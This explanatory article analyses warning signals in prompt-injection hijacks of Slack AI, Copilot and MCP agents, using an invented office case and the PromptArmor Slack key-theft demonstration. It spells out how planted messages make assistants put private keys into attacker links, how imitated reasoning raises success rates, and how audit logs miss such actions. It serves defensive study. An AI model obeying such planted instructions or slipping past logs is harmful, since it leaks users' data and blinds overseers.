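# Which warning signals were present in documented hijacks of AI assistants and agents

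## How is an AI assistant hijacked while its user is properly logged in?

In a hijack of an AI assistant, an outsider's input makes the assistant act for that outsider inside its user's legitimate session. Usually the attacker writes an email, a web page or a post in a public channel and waits for the assistant to read it during ordinary work. The attacker doesn't steal a password or log in. Researchers have demonstrated such hijacks against Slack AI, which answers questions using a company's chat messages; Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works across a company's mail and documents; and coding agents connected to GitHub, where programmers store and share software.

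A warning signal is evidence of a hijack that the system, its operator or its user could have observed. A stolen account usually produces the signal security teams know best, a login anomaly, meaning a new device, place or credential. Hijacking an assistant produces no such anomaly, because of how assistants put together the text they work from.

### How the context comes together

Every such assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. The text the model receives at a given moment is its context. In early chatbots, the context was little more than what the user had typed. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* contrasts those two-party conversations with current products, where the conversation may include content from many sources, including the internet.

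Much of the text an assistant reads comes from retrieval. A model's training data contains nothing about a firm's contracts or last Tuesday's email, so the assistant searches for documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the context for the model to use in its answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, described it as combining two memories, the knowledge fixed in the model during training and an outside store of text. They found that this gave more specific and more factual answers than a comparable model without the store. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how Copilot does this in the workplace. It can read its user's emails and any files that user can open, and what it retrieves goes into the prompt and influences the output.

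Anyone can send messages to an inbox that only the user can read. Even a search limited to what she may read can therefore return text by people she has never met and place it next to her private documents. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a 2024 report by the security company PromptArmor, documents a case in which an ordinary question brings the user's own private message and a stranger's message into the same context.

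Besides retrieving text, an assistant can act through tool calls. A developer gives the model a list of available tools with a description of each. When the model outputs a request in the right format, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call broadly, as any request through the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or otherwise act on information. Looking up a file and paying an invoice both count. The paper also points out that a tool can be a target and a source at once. For example, an assistant may read from an email inbox whose messages may carry an attacker's instructions.

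An agent is an assistant that makes a series of tool calls towards a goal with little or no human intervention between them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says an agent usually consists of a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access.

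Practice has moved the other way, partly because connecting an agent to other services has become easy. Each new data source used to need its own custom connection. In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections. A developer puts an MCP server in front of a service, and any assistant with an MCP client can then use it. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, among others. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that can take actions as well as look things up.

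The current version of the standard dates from 28 July 2026. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) explains that this version removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now independent of the others. The session that matters in a hijack is instead the period when services accept the user's login, whatever protocol carries the requests.

### Orders and data in one stream

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's context as a single continuous stream of tokens, the short fragments into which software cuts text. The stream contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers divide it with role tags, which label one stretch as the user's words and another as the output of a tool. The tags are also supposed to determine how much authority each stretch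 has. The model may use tool output to inform its answer, but it should never follow instructions found there.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers fixed that by sending the command and the typed-in values separately, so that the database can never run a value as a command. David C argues that no such fix exists for language models, because inside the model there is neither data nor instruction, "only ever 'next token'". His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV asking for approval, and the model may act on it as though the recruiter had written it.

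Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh role tags in a model's internal states. They trained simple classifiers on those states, using identical snippets of web text wrapped in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took a short conversation about gardening and tagged all of it as user text. In the model they studied most closely, the classifiers gave passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning an average score of 85 per cent as reasoning and 2 per cent as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion of roles was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

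Models do not obey every order they come across. In another test by Ye and colleagues, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a planted order to upload a file of secrets. When the order was stated plainly, it worked in at most 2 per cent of runs on all but one of the models, and in 26 per cent on the exception. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. The models date from 2025, so the exact rates will have shifted. The gap between the two conditions matters more, because it suggests that the models had learned to refuse familiar attacks but not to track where text comes from.

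Few people who work on prompt injection expect a complete fix. David C thinks it very possible that it will never be fully mitigated, and Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's judgement that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks seen in practice increasingly resemble social engineering, in which the attacker makes a harmful request sound routine, rather than blunt overrides.

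The term prompt injection dates from 2022. At first most people pictured the attacker as the user, typing tricks into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered attackers other than the user, and introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions placed in content that the AI later reads and follows. They demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4, and against code-completion tools. They noted that an attacker could leave the text on a public page for a search to find, email it to the victim, or trick the victim into pasting it. They likened processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program on one's own computer.

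### An invented hijack in four steps

Suppose Maria runs the office of a small engineering firm. Her AI assistant can search her mailbox and the firm's shared drive, and it can send email in her name. On Thursday morning she logs in as always, on her own laptop, with a code from her phone.

The attack began on Monday, when someone sent Maria a message that looked like a supplier's delivery notice but had a passage further down meant for an AI assistant. She glanced at the top and moved on. Nothing happened, and nothing would have happened unless an assistant retrieved the message.

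On Thursday, Maria asks for a summary of the week's deliveries. The search retrieves the notice because it is about deliveries. Maria's request and the stranger's passage are now in the same context.

The passage then includes a request for private data, the firm's client list, worded like a routine office task. The model sends a tool call to the shared drive. The drive's software checks that the call carries Maria's credential and that Maria is allowed to open the file. Both checks pass, so the software returns the list.

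In the last step, the model calls the mail system and sends the client list to an address that the attacker controls. The mail system accepts the message because it comes from Maria's account. Maria then gets her summary of the week's deliveries, which may well be accurate.

Every check worked as designed. Maria is allowed to read the client list and to email outside addresses, and she does both every week. Surapani and colleagues use the same pair, reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, as their example of two operations that are each allowed alone but become dangerous in sequence. They also trace a hijack through an inbox of invoices, where the agent passes the planted request to a second agent but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The service at the end of that chain can authenticate the caller, but it cannot detect that a line in somebody's email triggered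 the action.

Real cases differ from Maria's in some ways. Greshake and colleagues considered attacks in which the model's answer persuades the user to do something, so the outward action may be her clicking a link. An attacker who wants to change something, such as a payment or a piece of software, may not need private data.

Security researchers have long called a program in the assistant's position a "confused deputy", meaning that someone without the program's authority tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks the problem can't be fixed in them, as it could in the classical confused deputy.

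### The security delay and the cues it needs

Account theft is an older problem, and one of the better defences against it is a security delay. When something about the login or the device looks suspicious, the service holds any sensitive change for hours or days so the real owner has time to step in.

Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a short delay. When the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, anyone who wants to change the account password must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour, and pass the check again. Changing the passcode or the list of trusted devices requires the same steps. Apple says the delay is meant to let the owner mark the phone as lost before a thief who knows the passcode can lock them out. The phone may end the delay early if it detects that it has arrived somewhere familiar.

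Google's delays are longer. Under *Why your account recovery request is delayed*, Google can hold an unusual recovery request for a few hours to several days, depending on risk factors, while it notifies the owner, who can deny the request. *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action* requires people who are already signed in to confirm their identity before they change a password or download all the account's data. They must use a device or security key that has belonged to the account for at least seven days, and anyone who cannot may have to wait seven days. For business accounts, Google (2022) introduced a check that challenges the user if the session looks risky.

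These schemes vary in length and detail, but they all check for signs that the person using the account is not its owner. In Maria's case there are none. She is at work, a familiar place, and her laptop has been linked to the account for far longer than seven days. Her session does not look risky, since she is the one using it. The assistant acts with access that she gave it, and if its requests reach the drive from a data centre, they do so every Thursday. The attacker never logs in, so there is no second login to compare with hers and no login anomaly to detect.

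*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of security in multi-agent systems, summarizes the distinction: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." It lists token theft as a separate threat, in which the attacker copies a credential and replays it from a different context. Login checks exist to catch that change of context. A hijack can also lead to credential theft. If a hijacked assistant hands over a password or an access key and the attacker later uses it from another machine, a login anomaly may well appear, but by then the attacker already has the secret.

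A stricter identity check would not help much, because authentication only establishes who is calling. Whether that caller may take a particular action is a question of authorization. Surapani and colleagues stress that a valid token proves only that a request comes from a known system, not that the operation fits the current task or recipient. If the mail system had asked Maria whether it was really her, she could truthfully have said yes. A small exception is that Google's list of sensitive changes includes adding a forwarding address in Gmail, and a user who had only asked for a summary might be startled by a prompt about forwarding. But that list consists mostly of account settings and purchases, while opening one file and sending one email are ordinary uses of the account.

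Records examined afterwards are not much better at revealing a hijack. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker uses a procurement agent with excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Because these actions happen under a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late. Maria's firm would likewise find a log entry for an email that Maria appeared to have decided to send.

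If the system had held the outgoing message for an hour and sent Maria a notice showing the recipient, the attachment and the email that prompted it, she would still have had a fair chance to stop it. But something has to trigger the hold. The login can't, because Maria was properly logged in, so the trigger has to come from the text that entered the assistant's context, the data it opened or the destination of its output.

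## Which warning signals are tested, and when does a warning count as in time?

Eight of the nine signals concern what the assistant reads, opens, does or returns. The ninth, the login anomaly, is on the list for comparison because many existing controls depend on it. The examples come from the hijack in Maria's office.

| Signal | What it is | What a system has to log | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
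| Login anomaly | A new device, place or credential | Device, location and login method of each session | Someone opens Maria's mailbox from a phone she has never used |
| Outside author | The AI's context holds text by someone with no right to the private data in the same session | The author of each text, and who may read each file | The stranger's notice sits beside the client list |
| Instruction-like text | A classifier or filter finds content that seems to give orders to an AI | The filter's result for each text | A filter marks a passage in the notice |
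| Private-data read | The AI reads restricted data that the user's request did not name | The request, the files opened and their restrictions | Maria asks about deliveries and the assistant opens the client list |
| New destination | The output goes to an address, account or service this user or organisation has not used before | The full recipient of each output, and all earlier recipients | An email to an address nobody at the firm has written to |
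| Private data leaving | Restricted data appears in an output that people without access to it can see | The content and audience of each output | The client list in an email to an outsider |
| Task mismatch | An action does not serve what the user asked for | The request in words, and each action | Sending an email when Maria wanted a summary |
| Uncited source | A retrieved text shaped the answer but is missing from the sources shown | Texts retrieved and sources shown | The summary draws on the notice but doesn't list it |
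| Abnormal pattern | Volume, order of steps or failures differ from earlier runs | A history of comparable runs | A summary that normally takes two searches opens forty files |

### What real logs contain

Existing logs support some of these signals much better than others. Microsoft's documentation for the Copilot audit log lists, for each answer, the files and emails that Copilot opened, the sensitivity label of each, and whether a filter detected an injection in it. That is enough to check for instruction-like text, but checking for a private-data read also requires the user's request. The log identifies each prompt by number and has no field for its wording, so an investigator with only that entry couldn't tell whether Maria had asked for the client list. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* points out a risk of including text in such logs,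 which is that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could harvest company secrets from them.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a fuller minimum record: who started the work, which agent did it, the task, the relevant context, each tool action with its destination, any approvals, and the result. The sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) links each tool call to a session and to a step in the agent's plan. But it stores the user's intent only as a hash, which can confirm a match with a known text but can't be turned back into words, so a reviewer could read the agent's plan without knowing what the user wanted.

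Checking an operation against the user's request requires a rule for what counts as a mismatch. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a workable test, in which a model compares a single operation with the user's task. A file or service that the task doesn't name can still be legitimate if the task can't be completed without it. By that standard, Maria's assistant may open the week's delivery emails, even though she didn't name them, but it may not open the client list.

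An outside author seems to be the easiest signal to record, and *AgentKernel* (2026) compares two ways to record it. A system can mark the whole session as untrusted as soon as any outside text enters, which catches all outside text but marks far too much. It can instead mark individual items, which is more usable, but an attacker may write text that obscures which source an item came from. Even a known source doesn't show whether text was planted. *AgentSentry* (2026) notes that harmless and planted text can arrive through the same permitted tool, and Maria's real suppliers are outsiders too. The same paper finds that the abnormal pattern has a similar weakness as a signal, because legitimate work also takes unusual branches.

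Leaks of private data are easiest to spot when the data has a recognisable form. GitHub (2025) checks tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access credentials. A client list has no such form. Labelling it in advance is of limited help because, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the labels disappear once the data enters the model's context. If the model rewords the list, nothing in the new text marks it as restricted.

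The website's name is not enough to tell whether a destination is new. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a link can start at a trusted site and forward the request elsewhere. A familiar service also counts as a new destination when the account belongs to a stranger.

PromptArmor found a clear example of an uncited source in Slack AI, where an answer cited the user's private channel but not the attacker's message that had shaped it. It is simple to compare retrieved texts with displayed sources, but harder to prove that a particular text shaped the answer. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a method that removes the suspect text, reruns the task and checks whether the suspicious event still happens.

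### The lethal trifecta

Most of these signals are weak evidence on their own. Maria, for example, reads mail from strangers every day and sometimes sends client data out on purpose. Combinations are stronger evidence. The best known is the "lethal trifecta", which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defined in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an assistant with all three into fetching private data and sending it out. If any one is missing, the theft fails because the attacker's text never reaches the assistant, there is no private data to steal, or there is no way to send it out. Willison counts many things as external communication, including loading an image or offering the user a link to click. OpenAI uses a pair instead, a "source"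 through which an attacker can influence the system and a "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

The trifecta maps fairly directly onto the table. Untrusted content corresponds to an outside author, private data to a private-data read, and the way out to a new destination or private data leaving. But Willison was describing what a system can do. Maria's assistant had all three abilities from the day the firm installed it, so they were present on ordinary Thursdays as well as on the Thursday of the hijack. *ACaM* (2026) identifies such abilities from an agent's code before any session, including whether the agent accepts outside input and whether it may send secret data to an outside recipient. This helps in deciding whether to deploy the agent, but it can't show that a hijack is under way.

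A warning signal has to be an event in a particular session, such as the drive returning the client list that Thursday. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) falls between the trifecta and a warning signal, because it limits which of the trifecta's properties an agent may have within one session. The agent may have at most two of the three unless a human or another reliable check supervises it. Meta also widens the third property from communicating to changing anything, so the rule covers attacks that do damage without stealing data. An agent may switch properties during a session, for example by browsing the web first and opening internal systems only after losing its ability to communicate, so order matters under the rule, as it does for warning signals.

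Willison advises removing one of the three abilities, usually the ability to send data out. Watching for events instead keeps the assistant more useful, but a person or a program then has to notice them and act.

### Triggers and the moment of harm

A signal can protect Maria only if it feeds a trigger, which is a rule that delays an action or holds it for review when a given signal or combination of signals appears. An injection flag that an administrator reads a week later is still a signal, but it does not stop the action by itself.

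OpenAI's protection for links combines a signal with a trigger. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, keeps an index of addresses that exist on the public web. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the index. An address missing from the index is the signal, since an attacker may have had the model write private data into it. The trigger then makes the agent try another site or shows the user a warning before anything loads. OpenAI could keep the signal and make the trigger stricter, for example by blocking every unlisted address, but that would interrupt more ordinary work.

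Whether a trigger helps depends on the moment of harm, the step after which the damage can no longer be fully undone. In Maria's case, that moment comes when the client list reaches the attacker's mail server. After the list is opened, the firm can still keep the data from the attacker until the email leaves. When an agent posts private data on a public page, the moment comes as soon as outsiders can see the page, even if no one can prove that the attacker looked. In its advice to companies, OpenAI likewise asks responders to separate an unsafe attempt that a control blocked from an unauthorised effect that went through.

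Some leaks happen gradually. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes an attack that Ayush Paul found on Anthropic's Claude, in which the assistant spelled out personal details letter by letter by following a chain of links. The harm began with the first letter, but a hold after the third would still have protected most of the name.

A useful trigger therefore needs a signal that appears before the harm and an action that the system can hold. Maria's email meets both conditions, because the file is opened first and an email can wait. An image in an answer is harder to stop, because her browser would request it as soon as the answer appeared, so the system would have to hold the answer itself. An uncited source is hard to catch for a similar reason, since there is no list of sources to check until the answer is complete.

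Holding an action for review also achieves little if the reviewer approves it anyway. Willison reports a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 1,053 paid participants. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of participants refused it. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89 per cent of those commands.

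### Five verdicts

Each signal receives one of five verdicts in each case. "In time" means the signal was observable before the harm, even if the product at the time didn't record it. Such a signal may still not have been enough to stop the attack, because that also depends on whether the system could hold the action. "Too late" means the signal appeared only with or after the harm. "Evaded" means a control checked for the signal and the attack got past it. "Silent" means even complete logs would not have contained the signal, and "unknown" means the published evidence doesn't settle the question.

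In Maria's case, the login anomaly signal is silent. The private-data read is in time, because the drive returned the client list one step before the email left. If her summary omits the notice from its sources, that omission is a signal too, but it is too late because the email has already gone. The instruction-like text signal is evaded if the firm had a filter that scanned the notice and let it through. It is unknown if nobody knows whether there was a filter, or what one would have found.

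### The trouble with judging backwards

Knowing that a session ended in a hijack makes its ordinary steps look suspicious. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, caught this error in their own experiment. They had given four small language models tools whose descriptions were sometimes poisoned with an attacker's instructions. Their automatic grader took account of which runs were poisoned, so it counted the same permitted pair of tool calls as harmless in a clean run and as a successful attack in a poisoned one. When they rebuilt the grader to judge behaviour alone, 58 supposed attacks or attempts turned out to be authorised work. Three real transfers of protected data and one unauthorised forwarding remained. For the same reason, a step counts as a warning signal here only if it would have met the definition in a session that ended well.

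Some red flags are harder to spot at the time than they look afterwards. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, an account of a leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, Ravia (2025) identifies the "core red flag" in the attacker's email as a request for information from beyond the email itself. Many honest emails also ask their reader to look something up. Ravia adds that the instructions could easily pass as meant for the human recipient, which makes such an email inherently difficult to detect.

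Missing log entries create the opposite risk, that a signal was present but left no trace. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes a test in which a researcher asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Copilot did so, and the audit log stayed empty. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft reportedly fixed the flaw on 17 August 2025 and chose not to notify customers. For any Copilot incident before that date, an empty log is weak evidence that Copilot did not open a file, and it may be fairer to record the private-data-read signal as unknown than as silent.

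An investigator also can't always fill the gap by running the attack again. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, repeated identical actions with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own machines, and got different traces. A request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a text file. OpenClaw also kept no explicit log of which capabilities the agent had at a given time. Asking the agent for its reasons doesn't solve this. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) observes that the agent's explanation records only what it said, whereas a tool log can establish what the agent submitted and what came back.

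Many of the best-documented cases are demonstrations with no victim. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on repositories that the researchers had set up for the purpose, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers. Demonstrations often come with unusually good traces, but a staged account has no earlier runs to compare, so the abnormal pattern signal will often have to be recorded as unknown. A new destination is easier to judge, because an address the attacker created for the attack would also be new to a real company.

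The larger distortion is that failed attacks rarely get written up. Willison's 2025 post lists published exploits against more than a dozen AI products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 onwards, all of which worked. Yet OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of the tests. Willison reports that Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test Claude Code's automatic check, made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios and had no successes against three recent Claude models. He would like more independent confirmation, and so far his list is much better evidence of how defences fail than of how often. If a filter stopped a thousand attacks and missed one, the public record would probably include only the one it missed. The label "evaded" therefore shows that an attacker can get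 past a control, but not how often.

The people who find these attacks often sell protection against them. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* noted that Invariant Labs promoted its own security products alongside its finding, and Ravia's article recommends guardrails from his company, Aim. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of such products because a filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks still leaves a determined attacker a way in. This commercial interest is a reason to compare the companies' claims with the sequence of events, though the claims may still be true. Invariant proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, and it published the agent's full trace, so a reader can check whether that rule would have applied before the data became public. Ravia says that Aim's guardrails protect against attacks like EchoLeak but doesn't report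 testing them on the email used in that attack.

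## What could have warned of the Slack AI leak before the user clicked?

In August 2024 PromptArmor published a demonstration in which an attacker used Slack AI to get a secret out of a private channel he couldn't open. Anyone in a company's Slack workspace can open its public channels, but only a private channel's members can open that channel. When a user asks Slack AI a question, it searches her private channels and all the public ones, including those she has never joined.

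### From the private note to the click

In the demonstration, the user has saved an API key in a private channel with no other members. The key is a string of characters that lets a program use an outside service. The attacker, who has an ordinary account in the same workspace, creates a public channel, adds nobody else to it, and posts one message. In it, he mentions the service and instructs the assistant to answer questions about the key with a fake error notice and a link for logging in again. He also instructs the assistant to replace a dummy word in the link's web address with the key, so he doesn't need to know the key in advance.

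Later the user asks Slack AI for her key. The search puts both her note and the attacker's message into the same context, and she gets the fake error notice with the link. The link is worded as a prompt to log in again, and she would have to hover over it to see the address, which ends with her key. If she clicks, her browser requests that address from the attacker's server, and the attacker can read the key in the logs.

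The user's key leaks only when she clicks the link. Until then, it is only on her own screen, and she could close the answer without any harm.

PromptArmor also showed a phishing variant that involved no stored secret. The user asks for a summary of her manager's messages, and the attacker's post makes the assistant include a link to a page the attacker controls.

For the theft of the key, the verdicts are as follows.

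| Signal | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Login anomaly | Silent | The user and the attacker each used their own account as usual |
| Outside author | Silent or in time | The verdict depends on whether the system trusts the whole workspace |
| Instruction-like text | Unknown | Neither PromptArmor nor Slack reported whether a filter scanned the attacker's post |
| Private-data read | Silent | The user asked for that key by name |
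| New destination | In time | The link contained the attacker's address before the click |
| Private data leaving | In time | The link contained the key before the click |
| Task mismatch | In time | The user asked for a key and got a login link |
| Uncited source | In time | The answer omitted the attacker's post from its sources, and the user saw the answer before she clicked |
| Abnormal pattern | Unknown | A staged workspace has no earlier runs to compare |

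### Colleague or outsider?

The earliest warning in the case would have come from checking whether the user had ever joined the channel containing the attacker's post. The user had not, so this check would have marked the post as text from an outside author as soon as the search returned it, before the model began writing its answer. Slack, however, draws its boundary around the whole workspace. Under that rule, the attacker is a colleague whose post the user has every right to read, so the outside-author signal does not appear, however complete the logs are.

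A third boundary is stricter than both and closest to the signal's definition. It depends on whether the author of a text may read the private data in the same session. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft propose a rule of this kind in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email. The assistant must leave out any material that isn't open to both of them, unless Alice consents to its use. They argue that wording can't settle the matter, because Alice's manager might ask for the same revenue figure that an attacker wants, and the difference is who is asking.

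Applied to Slack, that rule would have kept the attacker's post and the key apart. But because only the user could open the channel that held the key, the rule would also have kept the key apart from every helpful post by a colleague. If the user asked how to use the key, for example, the rule would separate it from any public instructions for the service that the search found. Bhatt and colleagues also wrote the rule for people who take part in an exchange, such as the sender of an email, and it's debatable whether the author of an old public post counts as a participant.

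Channel membership is a workable compromise, but it would miss some attacks and flag some legitimate answers. An attacker could post in a channel that the whole company has joined, and his message would then count as inside text, though more people would see it and he would run a greater risk of discovery. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* makes the related point that a channel with one member could go unnoticed unless somebody searched for it. Many legitimate answers also draw on channels the user hasn't joined, since finding those is much of the reason to search a whole workspace. A narrower trigger might look for text from a single-member public channel in the same context as private data. People in a large workspace would be unlikely to notice such a channel, but software can easily check the number of members.

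According to Slack's current security documentation, its AI features can still use whatever the member can access, and an AI search never returns anything an ordinary search would not. Salesforce, which owns Slack, gives stricter advice to developers who build AI apps for the platform. It recommends a setting intended to limit an app to public channels the user has joined.

Both boundaries could fail if the instructions arrived in a file. On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI began to use uploaded files in its answers. PromptArmor predicted that an attacker could hide instructions in a PDF, for example as white text, and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack. The attacker wouldn't need a Slack account. PromptArmor had already finished testing and never tried this, but thought it was highly likely to work. If it worked, a log that treated the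 uploader as the author would show a trusted colleague as the source, perhaps in a channel the user reads every day.

### What the link gave away

Software could have read the link's address after the model wrote it and before anyone saw it. In a real company, the attacker's server would almost certainly be a new destination. The key at the end of the address also exactly matched a string that the search had just retrieved from a private channel, and a program can detect such a match without understanding either string. No private data had left yet, because only its owner could see the answer. But clicking the link would send the key to whoever ran the server, so a check that waited for the transfer would always be too late.

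A filter that looks for exact copies of private data will miss data that has been changed into another form. Bhatt and colleagues describe an email with a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and propose a meeting on the matching date, so that 7 million dollars becomes 7 May. A filter searching for the revenue figure would miss this, and so would the user if she read the draft before sending it. A long random key is harder to disguise as ordinary text, though an attacker could ask the model to scramble it. The link's destination would still be new, so it makes sense to check both the destination and the data in the link.

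The assistant's reading of private data was a useful warning in Maria's case but not here, because this user asked for exactly the secret the attacker wanted. PromptArmor noticed that her query also turned up other messages about API keys, and inferred that an attacker might be able to steal secrets he hadn't named. In such an attack, the assistant could be reading data beyond the request, which might give a warning in time.

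Anyone who compares the request with the full answer can see the task mismatch, because the answer is worded as a loading error but its link contains the key. Users would probably miss this, since real services often ask people to log in again. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic office, health and software tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, and only 8.6 per cent noticed the deception. Technical experts were often easier to deceive, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. This matters here because the likely victim of an API key theft is a developer.

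A filter for instruction-like text might have flagged the attacker's post, which spelled out what to display and which word to replace, but only if it scanned the messages that the search retrieved. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) describes real-time filters that analyse users' queries for prompt injection, but the query in this attack was an honest question. Slack also lists "context engineering" as a defence against injection but doesn't explain it. Even a filter that scans retrieved messages may not help much against a more careful attacker. OpenAI reports that systems that classify inputs as malicious or regular don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because the task becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

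### A citation that comes and goes

Slack AI shows sources with its answers, and PromptArmor thinks it should cite every message that contributed. In the key theft, it cited only the user's private channel. The attacker's post was also missing from the first page of search results, so the user could have checked her sources and found only her own note. In the phishing variant, the assistant cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor called the behaviour "fairly stochastic", meaning it seemed to vary by chance.

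This variation makes an uncited source a much less reliable warning signal. A trigger that relied on it might have fired in one demonstration but would not have fired in the other, although the attack was nearly the same. The attacker had not even tried to keep his post out of the citations, whereas the attacker in the Microsoft 365 Copilot leak had. Two demonstrations are too few to estimate a rate, but they do show that a complete list of sources is no evidence that an answer is safe.

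Missing citations would also be common in answers that hadn't been hijacked. A search usually returns more texts than the answer uses, so simply comparing retrieved with cited messages would flag nearly everything. A model's citations are also a poor guide to which texts shaped its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which the model relied on. They found that up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains that a correct citation can be unfaithful because a model that already knows an answer can write it first and then attach whichever passage fits. These papers study texts that the model cited but didn't use, while in the Slack leak the model used a text it didn't cite, but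 both problems make the displayed sources unreliable. The Slack answer's citation of the private channel was also correct, since the key did come from there.

Other methods try to trace an output to the texts in the context that led to it, without relying on the model's citations. *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025) both present this mainly as forensic work after an attack, and TracLLM's evaluation begins with an answer that a user, a developer or a detection system has already found to be wrong. Such tracing would help an investigator who already had the suspicious link, but it is less suited to deciding, for every answer, whether to show a link at all.

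When the citation did work, it warned that the answer drew on text from an outside author. For example, a user who asked about her manager's messages could see a source in a channel she had never heard of.

### Hold the link or warn the user

The best signals to act on are the link's new destination and the private data in the link, because both appear before the click and a program can check them. When a program detects them, Slack could withhold the link or show it with a warning.

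Warnings help, but only partly. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025), 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan played employees working through a mailbox that contained some phishing emails. With no aid, 74 per cent of the phishing attempts succeeded, compared with 57 per cent when the software showed the address again and asked for confirmation. The rate fell to 35 per cent when people had to pick out, highlight or retype the site's name before continuing, which took 7 to 10 seconds on average. The paper recommends using such tasks only sporadically.

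Their tasks draw attention to where a link leads, but in the Slack case what the link contains matters just as much. OpenAI's warning for unverified links tells users that the link may include information from their conversation, and its broader protection can show the exact information that would go to a third party. A developer who saw her own API key in such a notice would have a fair chance of understanding it at a glance. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that effective warnings interrupt the work and take little effort to verify. They also found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because users took them as a sign of openness. OpenAI says that frequent false alarms train people to click through without thinking.

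Holding back the link would be safer here, and the user would lose very little, because the assistant could have given her the key as plain text. Legitimate answers rarely need to put a private string into a link to an unfamiliar site. Having an administrator review the link would expose the secret to someone who may not be allowed to open the channel it came from. The system could instead drop the link and have the model answer again. OpenAI describes a similar option for ChatGPT, in which the software blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

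A warning at the click also can't help if data leaks without one. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, a later report, describes agents that people talk to through chat apps such as Slack and Telegram. These apps can automatically fetch a linked page to show a preview, and that request sends the whole address, including any secret in it. OpenClaw used through Telegram was exposed by default. With previews on, the secret leaks when the message arrives, so only a check before the agent posts the message could prevent the leak.

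### Slack's reply and its patch

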